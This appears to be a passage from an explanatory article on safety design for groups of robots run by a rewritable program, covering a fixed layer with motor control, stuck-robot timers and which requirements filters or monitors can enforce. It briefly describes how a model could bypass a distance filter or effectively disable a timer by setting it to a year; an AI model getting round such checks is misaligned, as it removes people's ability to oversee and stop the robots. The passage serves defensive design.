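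For a group of robots, the fixed part should probably include the distance filter, the timer that detects a stuck robot, the code that requests help and the code that accepts new programs. It also needs sole control of the motors, because otherwise the rewritable program could bypass the filter. Running the fixed part as a separate process would let it stop the robot if the rewritable program crashed or went into an endless loop.

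The existing timer started only when the leader itself stopped, so keeping it fixed would not have saved the abandoned robots. Each robot would need its own fixed timer, or the leader would need one that covers the whole group.

Fixed code also builds in its author's assumptions. A timer that treats 30 seconds without movement as a fault suits robots that are supposed to keep driving, but it will make every robot call for help if the next mission is to stand guard at a door. The model therefore needs to be able to adjust the timer, but if it can set the limit to a year, it can in effect switch the timer off. A reasonable compromise is to let the model choose a value within a range that a person has set.

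### Which requirements can be enforced

A filter can enforce a requirement if the current state of the robots shows which commands would break it. Other requirements depend on the past, the future or robots that are out of sight.

| Requirement | Information needed | What is possible during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | One robot's own speed | A filter can enforce it |
| Minimum distance | Positions and speeds of nearby robots | A filter can enforce it, with allowances for delay, braking and conflicts |
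| Finishing the task | What will happen later | A monitor can check a deadline |
| Fair waiting times | How long each robot has already waited | A monitor can compare the times, and a planner can change who goes first |
| Leaving nobody behind | A list of all the robots and where they are | A monitor can call the roll, but some robots may have to turn back |

Checking each moment separately isn't enough to ensure fairness. Suppose a robot always yields at a crossing, each of the others takes four seconds to pass, and a new one arrives every four seconds. Each decision to yield is sensible, but the robot waits forever. The conditions that Rostomyan and colleagues derive allow this, because the researchers define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped and none has cleared the crossing.

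Deadlines make some of these requirements checkable. But by the time a monitor reports a missed deadline, the requirement has already failed, so the alarm is useful only if a person or another program can still respond.

Sometimes a developer can turn a requirement about the whole group into a limit that applies at every moment. To avoid leaving robots behind, the filter could also enforce a maximum distance that stops each robot from driving out of radio range of the one following it. But if the last robot breaks down, the one ahead of it must stop at the edge of radio range, then the one ahead of that, until the whole group has stopped.
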